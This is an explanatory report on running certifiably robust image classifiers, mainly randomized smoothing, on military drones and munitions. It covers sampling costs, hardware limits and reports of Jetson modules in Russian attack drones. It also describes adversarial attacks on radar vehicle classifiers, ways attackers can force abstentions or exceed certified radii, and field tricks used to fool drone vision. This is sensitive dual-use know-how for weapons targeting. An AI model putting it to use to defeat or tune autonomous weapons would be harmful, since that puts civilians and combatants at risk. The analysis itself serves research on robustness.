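# The running cost of certifiably robust AI models on drones, munitions and other small military hardware

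## What a robustness certificate is, and the three computations behind it

A certifiably robust model is a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, whose answer on a given input comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the answer. The guarantee matters most where someone is trying to deceive the model, and warfare is the clearest example. It also requires computation, sometimes a great deal, because the most widely applicable method runs the same neural network hundreds or thousands of times on every image. Limits on size, weight and power (SWaP) leave a small drone or guided munition with a small processor and only milliseconds for each camera frame. The amount of computation needed depends on the method and on whether anyone needs the guarantee during the mission or only before delivery.

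### Testing a classifier and certifying it

Researchers often use MSTAR to train classifiers that identify vehicles in radar images. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes it as a public benchmark from two US defence research bodies, DARPA and AFRL, made up of radar images of military ground vehicles such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks to tell ten MSTAR vehicle types apart. The networks correctly classified 96 to 99.7% of unaltered test images. The team then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that uses a network's gradients to search for the most damaging pixel changes. Averaged over the eight networks, PGD turned 73% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

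A change to the input chosen in this way to make the model answer wrongly is called an adversarial perturbation. The attackers in this experiment had full copies of the networks and edited image files directly, which is much easier than spoofing a radar in the field. But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a perturbation built against a substitute model can also work against the real target, so keeping the network secret is weak protection.

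Hardening a model and then testing it against every known attack has a poor record. NIST recounts a string of published defences that looked sound against weak attacks but fell to stronger ones, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 such defences in a single study. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that a test can establish only that one particular attack found nothing. A better attack may still succeed later. Certification instead proves a statement about all perturbations within a set, including those nobody has thought of yet.

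### Certificate, radius and certified accuracy

A certificate is in the end a yes-or-no rule, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define it that way. Write f for the classifier, x for the input and r for a perturbation size. Then

cert(x) = 1 implies f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

The rule must be sound, meaning that a yes is always correct (or, for methods that use random sampling, correct except with a small stated probability). It need not be complete, so a no may mean either that a harmful perturbation exists or only that the method was too crude to rule one out. The certified radius of an input is the largest r for which the answer is yes.

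The definition does not require f(x) to be correct. If the classifier mistakes a tank for a truck, and makes the same mistake on every nearby image, the certificate is still valid. The usual measure of a certified model is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at r or beyond. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14 with the standard sampling method. Certified accuracy was only 56.1%, because about one image in seven had a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

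Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best settings for each radius. The settings for larger radii also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, from 67% with those used at 0.5 to 44% with those used at 3.0.

### What a radius measures

A radius means little without knowing how distance is measured. Two measures are common. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an attacker changes three pixels of a grey image by 3, 4 and 12 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ distance is 12 and the ℓ2 distance is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. Most papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, which makes these distances 0.047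 and 0.051.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances nearly agree when three pixels are altered but diverge when many are. Cohen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and raising each by a single level, which no human would notice, already gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52. A certificate of ℓ2 radius 1.0 does not cover that change, and its equivalent ℓ∞ radius is about two thirds of one grey level.

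In the radar example, the image-quality figures that Zhang and colleagues give for PGD correspond to a typical change of about 7 grey levels per pixel. By the same arithmetic, that would be an ℓ2 distance of roughly 3.4 on an image of 128 by 128 pixels, beyond the largest radius in the ImageNet results above. Their own attack isn't designed to keep pixel distances small. It warps the image by sliding parts of it sideways, and even a slight shift of a bright edge changes many pixels a lot. The warp flipped 82% of one network's correct answers, and still flipped 80% after the team added random smoothing noise as a defence. The team computed no certificates, so the result doesn't show that any certificate failed. But a certificate covers only the perturbations in its stated set, and an enemy can use others.

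### Two families of method

*Robust Privacy* (2026) divides certification methods into probabilistic ones, which use random sampling, and deterministic ones, which compute a conservative bound on the network's possible outputs.

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic certificate. It runs an ordinary classifier, the base network, on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most frequent answer. The classifier that answers by this vote is called the smoothed classifier, and a theorem converts the winning answer's share of the vote into a certified ℓ2 radius. The theorem assumes nothing about the base network, so the method works with any architecture, which is a major advantage. The drawback is that the base network must run on all n noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues take 2,000 as a typical n; Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. The certificate can be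 wrong with a small probability α, which the user sets (0.1% in most of the Cohen experiments).

Deterministic methods suit small hardware only if the network's structure or training keeps its sensitivity low enough for a quickly computed bound to be useful. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes one such check. A constant, computed once per model, limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Certifying an input then takes one forward pass (one run of the network on one input) and a check that the winning score leads every other by more than the constant times the radius. Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input on a laptop processor. The drawback is lower certified accuracy. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, a network of this family reaches 35% with one pass per image, against 56%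 for smoothing with 2,000 passes, though the two use different architectures. Other deterministic methods use exact solvers and accept more ordinary networks, but NIST lists poor scaling and heavy computation among their limits, and they are poor candidates for a drone.

### Three computations

People use the phrase "running a certified model" for at least three activities, which differ in who does the work and how long they have to do it.

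| Computation | Who performs it, and where | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline certification | The developer or an outside evaluator, on a workstation or server, before fielding | The project's schedule | A radius for each test input; certified accuracy for the whole set |
| Runtime prediction | The fielded device, on each input it receives | The latency budget, the longest time the system may take per input | The certified model's answer, without a radius |
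| Runtime certificate | The fielded device, on each input it receives | The same latency budget | Whether the answer to this particular input is certified |

Offline certification can take days. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, with a desktop graphics card. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images takes about 42 hours. ImageNet took 110 seconds per image, and they settled for a sample of 500. These times are only a nuisance for a test laboratory. Murray notes that before deployment, the model can be run in any number format, with whatever measurements help the proof.

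The days of computing certify only individual test images, and the drone's camera will capture different ones. Each certificate also applies to only one exact mathematical function, and the fielded device may compute a slightly different one. A proof that assumes perfect arithmetic can fail on a processor that rounds. Murray found no certified test image that rounding put at risk in normally trained networks at the usual radii. But after planting large cancelling constants in a digit-recognition network, Murray found that 24 of 9,549 certified images had false certificates, though the network's accuracy hardly changed.

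The two families differ most in runtime prediction. In the deterministic family, a prediction is an ordinary forward pass. A smoothed classifier has to run its vote for every prediction, although predicting the answer alone takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius does. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues got an ImageNet answer in 0.15 seconds, at 65% accuracy. When the vote is too close, the procedure abstains from answering, which happened on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by slightly altering an image to push the vote towards a tie.

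Certifying the smoothed classifier in the laboratory does not certify a system that runs the base network once per frame in the field. The certificates apply only to the result of the vote, and a single run of the base network involves no vote, even though it uses the same weights.

A device that holds the vote is protected, up to the small failure probability, on every input whose original version had a large enough radius, but it needs a runtime certificate to tell which inputs those are. The device takes the image it received, which an enemy may already have altered, and checks whether the answer is the same for every image within distance r of it. If so, and if the enemy moved the image by no more than r, the original is among those images and would have received the same answer. The device can act on the answer if the check passes and abstain if it fails.

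This last computation takes the most processing. Zargarbashi and colleagues count 2,000 passes for smoothing, 50 to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that computing the standard smoothing certificate for a single CIFAR-10 image takes 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer module for robots and cameras.

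### A simple model of the cost

For any of the three computations the first estimate is a multiplication:

time per input = number of passes × time of one pass × (1 − batching saving)

energy per input = average power × time per input

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) also uses the second line to calculate energy from measurements on the Jetson AGX Orin, a larger module in the same Nvidia range. The first line fits the ImageNet timings above reasonably well, since 100 passes in 0.15 seconds is 1.5 milliseconds each and 100,000 in 110 seconds is 1.1 milliseconds each.

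On the AGX Orin, the whole road-sign detection pipeline in *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) has a median time of 9.73 milliseconds per frame and uses 103.8 millijoules, idle power included. These figures are only a rough stand-in for one pass of a compact model on embedded hardware, because a detector is not a classifier and the pipeline does more than run the network. For one frame, 100 such passes would take about a second and 10 joules, 2,000 would take 19 seconds and 208 joules, and 100,000 would take 16 minutes and about 10 kilojoules.

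Batching, which means sending several inputs through the network together, lowers these figures most when a single pass leaves much of the processor idle. On the older Jetson Nano, *On the Sustainability of AI Inferences in the Edge* (2025) found that batches of 16 to 32 cut the time per sample by up to 20%, but that batches too large for the memory made latency worse. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) reports that batching used up to 20 times less energy per sample on a Jetson Orin Nano, for networks so small that the overhead of starting each operation took up most of the time. Smoothing can batch without delay because the noisy copies of one frame are all available at once, whereas a camera pipeline that batches frames has to wait for them to arrive. Still, a 20% saving would only reduce 19 seconds to about 15, and a model large enough to keep the processor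 fully busy with one input may save less.

Offline certification can always run on a server, so the open question is whether either of the other two computations can run on the fielded device within its latency and power limits. If only offline certification is feasible, the next question is what the guarantee covers once the drone or munition is deployed.

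## What drones, munitions and edge processors can spend

A drone that runs randomized smoothing onboard can use only the processor it carries, which must fit the platform's size, weight and power (SWaP) limits. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023) examines how these limits affect object detectors, which are models that find and label things in an image. The graphics boards that run the best detectors are too big for a small drone and draw more power than its battery can sustain. The smallest detector in the YOLOv7 family can run on a low-power chip because it needs 60 times fewer calculations than the largest, but it scores 38.7% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 57% for the largest. Designers of small drones therefore give up a good deal of accuracy to run even one forward pass per frame, and randomized smoothing requires dozens or thousands of passes on the same hardware.

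### Processors in fielded weapons

The best-documented processor in these weapons is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a commercial range that includes the Orin Nano and the AGX Orin. On 24 August 2026 the New York Times reported that a Russian Molniya drone carrying one had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July, after choosing its final target without an operator. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), attributes the account to Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The reporters photographed the modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that these were Jetson Orins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The hardware is therefore well established, but the claim that the drones chose targets alone comes from one side in the war. Some physical evidence supports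 that claim, since the drones had cameras but no antennas, and investigators say the unencrypted code listed the kinds of object to attack.

The evidence for other Russian weapons is thinner. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a V2U strike drone and found a Jetson Orin. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) adds a second find, in a camera-equipped Shahed-136 from June 2025. The agency announced a third, in the S-71M cruise missile, on 12 August 2026. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), the agency claims only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, and Volný's *Ukrajinská rozvědka*, a Czech report, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the find.

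In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counted nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 component records in the agency's public database in mid-November. An entry shows that a part was found in a type of weapon, but not how many of those weapons carry it. Jetson Orin modules also vary widely in speed, and most of the reports don't specify the model.

Ukrainian drones can carry much smaller computers. Khomenko (2025), in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, reported a $50 million US contract for 33,000 Skynode S guidance computers from the US-German company Auterion, with delivery planned by the end of 2025. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes a cheaper module, the TFL-1, which costs $50 to $100 according to RBC-Ukraine. With The Fourth Law's system, a human still finds the target and commits to the strike,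 and the machine handles only the last stretch of the flight (DroneXL, 2026).

Use of AI drones has grown quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side had used them at scale. By August 2026, Meduza was describing machine vision as in use at scale, though only for locking onto a target that an operator had already chosen. None of these reports mentions a certified model, but people are already trying to fool the uncertified ones. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. A sheet across a tank is a far larger change to the image than the pixel radii in the smoothing results above cover.

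### Battery, heat, memory and price

The battery is only a weak limit on smoothing. Militarnyi lists a 34 ampere-hour battery for the V2U and a flight time of up to an hour. If the battery runs at about 22 volts, which is common for drones of this kind, it holds roughly 750 watt-hours, and the V2U draws about 750 watts on average over an hour-long flight. A 15-watt computer would account for 2% of that. Extra passes take longer but don't push a given processor beyond its power limit.

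Power becomes a problem when the passes have to keep up with the camera. If each pass again uses 103.8 millijoules, as in the road-sign pipeline, running 100 passes on each frame at 30 frames a second would take about 310 watts. Running 2,000 passes per frame would take 6.2 kilowatts, eight times the V2U's total power use, including flight.

All of that power turns into heat, and small guidance computers have to shed it without a fan. The Skynode S consumes only 4 to 6 watts, but Auterion's *Datasheet* lists a 24-gram heatsink for its 14-gram circuit board. The heatsink takes up 15 of the unit's 21 millimetres of height. Auterion's larger AI Node, whose processor module draws up to 15 watts, weighs 209 grams according to Defense Advancement's *NDAA-Compliant Software-Defined Ecosystem For Next-Generation Robotics & Autonomous Vehicle Platforms*. Smoothing suits such hardware poorly because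 it keeps the processor continuously busy, and a chip that gets too hot slows down.

Memory mainly limits how many noisy copies the processor can handle at once. Smoothing reuses one set of network weights, so the model itself needs no extra memory, but the copies do. Two thousand copies of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels hold 301 million values, which take up 1.2 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format before the network has computed anything. The Skynode S has 4 gigabytes for all its software, so it would have to process the copies in small batches and lose some of the efficiency of batching.

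The classifier also has to share the processor with other software. The Skynode S runs flight-control software on the same unit. The V2U appears to navigate by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain, and its computer also has to recognise objects. Miller and Lohn list competition from ordinary software and from other AI models among the standard constraints on onboard AI. If navigation and tracking take half of the processor's time, only half as many passes are left for voting.

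Price may be the hardest limit on a weapon that flies once. Defence Matters reports that a Vyriy-10 attack drone fitted with the TFL-1 costs 18,500 hryvnias, roughly $450. The cheapest Jetson Orin costs $249, more than half the price of that drone. The Skynode contract works out at about $1,500 per unit, although the sum may cover more than hardware. A buyer who wants a faster processor for certification has to buy one for every munition fired, with money that could buy more munitions.

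### Rated speed and real speed

The hardware falls into four classes: single-board computers; small Jetson modules; larger Jetson modules and FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular network); and servers mounted in vehicles. Makers quote speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. One pass of ResNet-50, the base network in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, takes about 8.2 billion operations. Dividing a device's rated operations per second by that figure, and then by 30, gives the theoretical maximum number of passes per frame of 30-frame-per-second video.

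| Class | Example | Power | Memory | Rated speed | Ceiling on passes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer | Skynode S | 4–6 W | 4 GB | 2.3 TOPS | 9 |
| Small Jetson | Xavier NX, in the AI Node | up to 15 W | 8 GB | 21 TOPS | 85 |
| Larger Jetson | Orin NX | up to 40 W | up to 16 GB | 157 TOPS | 640 |
| Larger Jetson | AGX Orin, top of the range | up to 60 W | up to 64 GB | 275 TOPS | 1,100 |

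The Skynode S has the same type of processor core as the Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's single-board computer, plus a small accelerator for neural networks. Even if that accelerator ran at its full rated speed and did nothing else, it could not finish ten passes of a network this size per frame, so a board like this cannot run smoothing at camera speed.

The Jetsons have higher rated speeds, but real programs run far below them. One reason is that speed depends on number format. The Xavier NX reaches 21 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers but only 6 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to *Auterion Launches NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX-Powered AI Node*. Nvidia's ratings also add together the speeds of the graphics processor and separate accelerators, which a single network rarely keeps busy at the same time. For the Orin range, the ratings assume that half of the network's weights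 are zero. The processor also spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or starting operations.

The AGX Orin runs the road-sign pipeline in 9.73 milliseconds per frame, so it completes three runs in the time of one video frame, against a ceiling of 1,100 passes for ResNet-50. The comparison is crude because the networks differ and the pipeline also does other work. But a designer who estimated speed by dividing the processor's rating by the network's operation count could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and only a measurement on the actual device would show the size of the error.

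### From flying speed to computing time

At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds. How much delay a drone can tolerate beyond that depends on its speed. According to company figures reported by the Kyiv Post, a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones tracks stationary targets from up to 500 metres away while the drone flies at up to 120 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a drone covers 1.1 metres per frame, 3.3 metres in 100 milliseconds, and the whole 500 metres in 15 seconds.

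These figures give two separate time budgets. Tracking an object has to keep pace with the camera, so each frame gets 33 milliseconds. The system might need to identify the object only once or a few times during the approach, so each identification could take seconds.

| Passes, at 9.73 ms each | Time | Distance flown at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| 50 | 0.5 s | 16 m |
| 100 | 1 s | 32 m |
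| 2,000 | 19 s | 650 m |

A vote of 50 or 100 passes takes far longer than the time available per frame but could finish during the approach. The drone would arrive before a certificate from 2,000 passes was ready. These times also assume an AGX Orin, which is far more powerful than any processor a $50 module could contain.

A longer approach helps only in part. DroneXL reports that The Fourth Law's system lets an operator designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away. At the same speed, that distance would allow 30 seconds, enough for one 2,000-pass certificate. But the certificate would cover an image taken at the start of the approach, when the target fills the fewest pixels. One Ukrainian manufacturer, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, said in May 2025 that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. If recognition becomes possible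 only at 250 metres, 7.5 seconds remain.

Delay matters more when the target is moving. The system that DroneXL describes can engage a vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, which moves 22 metres in a second. If a certificate takes a second to compute, it is still valid for the image it started from but does not cover the camera's current image, in which the vehicle may have turned or driven behind a tree.

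### Sizing for the worst case

Average processing time is a poor guide to whether a system will meet its deadlines. A classifier that usually takes 20 milliseconds but needs 80 on one frame in twenty would average 23 milliseconds, within the 33 available, yet miss its deadline more than once a second. Each late answer either delays the next frame or goes unused. Engineers of real-time systems therefore reserve enough time for the slowest case they expect, including a hot processor and other software running at full load. In Tech Briefs, an executive of EdgeCortix, a chip maker that sells hardware for this market, lists deterministic latency (a predictable time per input) among the typical requirements for compact generative models on such devices. Predictable timing is at least as important for a classifier that steers something.

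The 9.73 milliseconds for the road-sign pipeline is a median, so half of the frames took at least that long, and a designer would have to reserve more time. One advantage of smoothing with a fixed number of samples is that it runs the same number of passes on every image. A method that stops early on easy images is faster on average, but a hard image may still need the full number of passes, so the designer must either reserve time for them or let the system abstain when time runs out. An enemy who can deliberately make images hard can also make these longer runs common.

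### Platforms with more to spend

Larger platforms escape many, but not all, of these limits. Miller and Lohn report that Tesla designed its self-driving chip to use only 100 watts, despite the car's large battery, because safety rules and industry standards put the computer on a separate power supply. Waymo claims to use server-grade graphics processors in its vehicles. A military truck or ship can run a server from its engine or generator and cool it with fans. The buyer can also spread the cost over years of use, which isn't possible with a munition.

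These platforms often also have more time. Cohen and colleagues' desktop graphics card needed 1.1 to 1.5 milliseconds per ImageNet pass, so a vehicle or ground station with a similar card could compute a 2,000-pass certificate in two to three seconds. That is too slow for every frame of a video but practical for a still image that an analyst is about to examine. A surveillance aircraft circling an area can photograph the same vehicle again and wait for the result.

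A small drone could in principle send its images to such a server for processing, but only while its radio link works. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes how both sides in Ukraine have jammed communications and cut front-line units off from their headquarters. TAF built its module to take over when the link to the operator fails, at which point a remote server can't help the drone.

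## How many network runs randomized smoothing needs

A drone that has lost its radio link must run every forward pass itself, so whether it can use randomized smoothing depends largely on the sample count n. The n it needs depends on the radius the user wants and on whether the device must compute a certificate or only an answer. Cohen and colleagues wrote an algorithm for each task, and newer methods still use both as the baseline.

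### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Write f for the base network, x for the image and ε for the noise. The noise shifts every pixel value by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives whichever answer f is most likely to give on a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

Let p be the probability of that winning class. If f answers "tank" on 90% of all possible noisy copies, then g answers "tank" and p is 0.9. The theorem states that g keeps its answer under every change to the image whose ℓ2 size is below

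R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9, 2.33 at 0.99 and 3.09 at 0.999. With σ = 0.25, an image has a radius of 0.58 if 99% of its noisy copies get the same label. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues found this close to what usually happens.

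The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The old and new clouds overlap, and f treats a given point the same way whichever cloud it came from, so a small move can change only some of the votes. The damage is greatest when all the points that f does not call a tank lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. In that worst case a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the two answers, and the tank's share of the vote falls from p to

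Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), and any other network with the same p keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve on this radius knowing only p, because for any larger change some base network with the same p would give a different answer. A bigger certificate takes more noise, a higher p or extra knowledge about the network.

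The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f can recognise noisy images, which an ordinary network can't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares networks trained with and without noise at σ = 0.5. Standard smoothing classified 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with noise training and 8.4% without it, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%. Before applying smoothing to an existing target-recognition model, a developer therefore has to retrain the model on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it.

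### PREDICT, for an answer without a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so both algorithms estimate it by sampling. PREDICT, the algorithm for runtime prediction, runs f on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then uses a significance test to compute the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g's true answer is at most α.

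This test is easy to pass. At α = 0.001, 11 votes are enough if they all agree, since a fair coin lands the same way 11 times in a row in only one of 1,024 trials. With 25 votes, the winner needs at least 21. With 100 votes, a split of 67 to 33 is enough, and with 1,000 votes, about 55% is. Extra samples help only when the vote is close, which it isn't for most images.

In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, raising n from 100 to 10,000 increased the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds but raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%. The share of wrong answers also rose, from 23% to 30%, because g itself misclassifies most of the images on which the 100-sample vote had abstained. For a weapon, abstaining on such an image is better than making a confident mistake, so 100 samples may be the better choice even without a tight time limit.

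Accuracy can fall when the vote uses far fewer samples. *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tested n = 1, 25 and 100 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, with σ = 0.5. Accuracy on unattacked images was 61.7% with 100 samples and 49.4% with 25, a drop the team attributed to more frequent abstention. With a single sample, accuracy was 66.0%. A single vote can't be tested for a clear majority, so the classifier never abstains and loses no accuracy that way.

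The team concluded that skipping the test does not reduce accuracy in practice. A drone designer could save 99% of the computing time by running one sample instead of 100, but the certificate would not cover the result, because it applies only to the vote. If f classifies 60% of noisy copies of an image as a tank, g always returns "tank", while a single run returns some other answer 40% of the time.

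Accuracy was low at all three sample counts under the team's own attack, which changes the background of an image more than the foreground. At the attack's weakest setting, which changes foreground pixels by up to 4 grey levels and background pixels by up to 20, accuracy was 19.8% with one sample, 9.1% with 25 and 13.7% with 100. If half of the image is background, this attack can reach an ℓ2 distance of about 3.1, four times the largest radius that 100 samples can certify at this noise level. The experiment therefore shows how little a certificate helps outside its radius and is weak evidence about how many samples to use.

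A small n also gives an attacker more room to force abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie. For a vote of 100 to return an answer more than nine times in ten, the winning class needs a true share of about 73%. By the worst-case formula above, the share is guaranteed to stay that high only if the attacker's change to the image is at least about 0.6σ smaller than the certified radius. With 1,000 votes, that gap shrinks to about 0.2σ. A designer who worries about forced abstentions as much as misclassifications therefore has a reason to use the larger vote.

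### CERTIFY, for an answer with a radius

A certificate requires a lower bound on p, and knowing which class leads is not enough. CERTIFY gets the bound in four steps:

1. Run f on a small pilot sample of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count the votes k for the guessed class.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p. This is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α.
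4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the radius formula and return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the class that wins a small sample has often won partly by chance, so counting the same votes again would overstate p. A wrong guess in the pilot does little harm, because the guessed class then usually fails to reach one half in the larger sample and CERTIFY abstains. The guess can come from any source that doesn't depend on the n votes, so a tracker could reuse its answer from the previous frame and skip the pilot runs.

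Now suppose that the votes could not be better and all n copies agree. A class with probability p wins n votes in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives the lower bound

p = α^(1/n), and so the largest possible radius is σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This limit applies even to a perfectly stable network, because it depends on the sample size and not on the image. At α = 0.001, nine unanimous votes certify nothing, and ten give a bound of 0.501. The table shows the results for larger samples when all the copies agree and when 99% of them do.

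| Sample count n | Lower bound on p, all votes agree | Radius, all votes agree | Radius, 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

Each tenfold increase in n brings the bound about ten times closer to 1, but the radius grows by less each time. This is because the bell curve's tail thins out so quickly that the required n grows roughly like e^(R²/2σ²). A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes.

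The last column matters more for a device with little time. If 99% of copies agree, the radius cannot exceed 2.33σ, however many samples the device takes. Going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 adds only 0.31σ. The very large sample counts in research papers make the radius much larger only for images on which nearly every noisy copy gets the same answer.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of images correctly at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0, because the limit on the certified radius was 3.81 × 0.25 = 0.95.

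### Paying with noise instead of samples

Since the radius is proportional to σ, more noise can replace a great many samples. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 at α = 0.001, a unanimous vote must have at least the following size:

| Noise level σ | Radius 1.0 as a multiple of σ | Votes needed, if all agree | ImageNet accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4σ | 218,000 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 2σ | 301 | 57% |
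| 1.00 | 1σ | 40 | 44% |

The accuracies come from Cohen and colleagues. Going from the first row to the last cuts the number of network runs by a factor of more than 5,000 and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 23 points. The vote counts are minimums because they assume unanimity. Heavier noise hides more of the object, so dissenting votes become more common, and each one requires further samples. The middle row looks the most attractive for a small processor. It lowers accuracy by ten points and allows certification within a few hundred runs, at least for the clearest images.

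Reducing the failure probability takes far fewer extra samples than enlarging the radius. Squaring α and doubling n leaves α^(1/n) unchanged, so twice the samples cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million. The extra samples may be worthwhile on a video feed. A device that issued 30 certificates a second at α = 0.001 could produce a false one every 33 seconds on average. At one in a million, the interval would be nine hours.

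Some applications need only small radii, so they can use small samples. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a classifier for computer-network traffic whose base network is a language model, so each pass takes a lot of compute. Its certificates use 20 pilot samples and n = 200, at the usual α of 0.001. With standard noise, 200 unanimous votes can certify a radius of up to 1.83σ, or 0.46 at the lowest noise level tested. That is more than enough for the largest radius the team evaluated, which was 0.15.

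Camera images are harder to protect. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) points out that the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. At σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote of 100 runs then protects against a change of a quarter of one grey level in every pixel, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 runs protects against 0.63 of a grey level. Both are below one grey level, the smallest change to every pixel that an ordinary image file can record.

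### Measured times

The table below gives published times for certifying one image with n = 100,000, and the number of passes that would fit into one frame of 30-frame-per-second video. The last column applies the formula for unanimous votes to that number of passes, leaving out the pilot sample. The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues. The other rows are the timings for plain sampling in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, which also proposes a faster method.

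| Processor | Base network | Images | Time per image | Passes per frame | Largest radius from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, desktop | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 110 s | 30 | 0.82σ |
| A100, server | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 123.5 s | 27 | 0.75σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8 s | 36 | 0.94σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 33.3 s | 100 | 1.50σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 690.9 s | 5 | none |
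| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | CIFAR-10 | 240.2 s | 14 | 0.28σ |

SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are compact networks meant for small devices. On the Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet was almost three times as fast as SqueezeNet. Within one frame, the Pi running SqueezeNet can't collect even the 11 votes that PREDICT needs. The Jetson running SqueezeNet can collect exactly 100, so it could in principle return the smoothed classifier's answer at camera speed for very small images.

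A full certificate takes 33.3 seconds even with the fastest of the small-device combinations, more than twice the 15 seconds that a drone has for its approach at 120 kilometres per hour. The drone would fly 1.1 kilometres before the certificate was ready.

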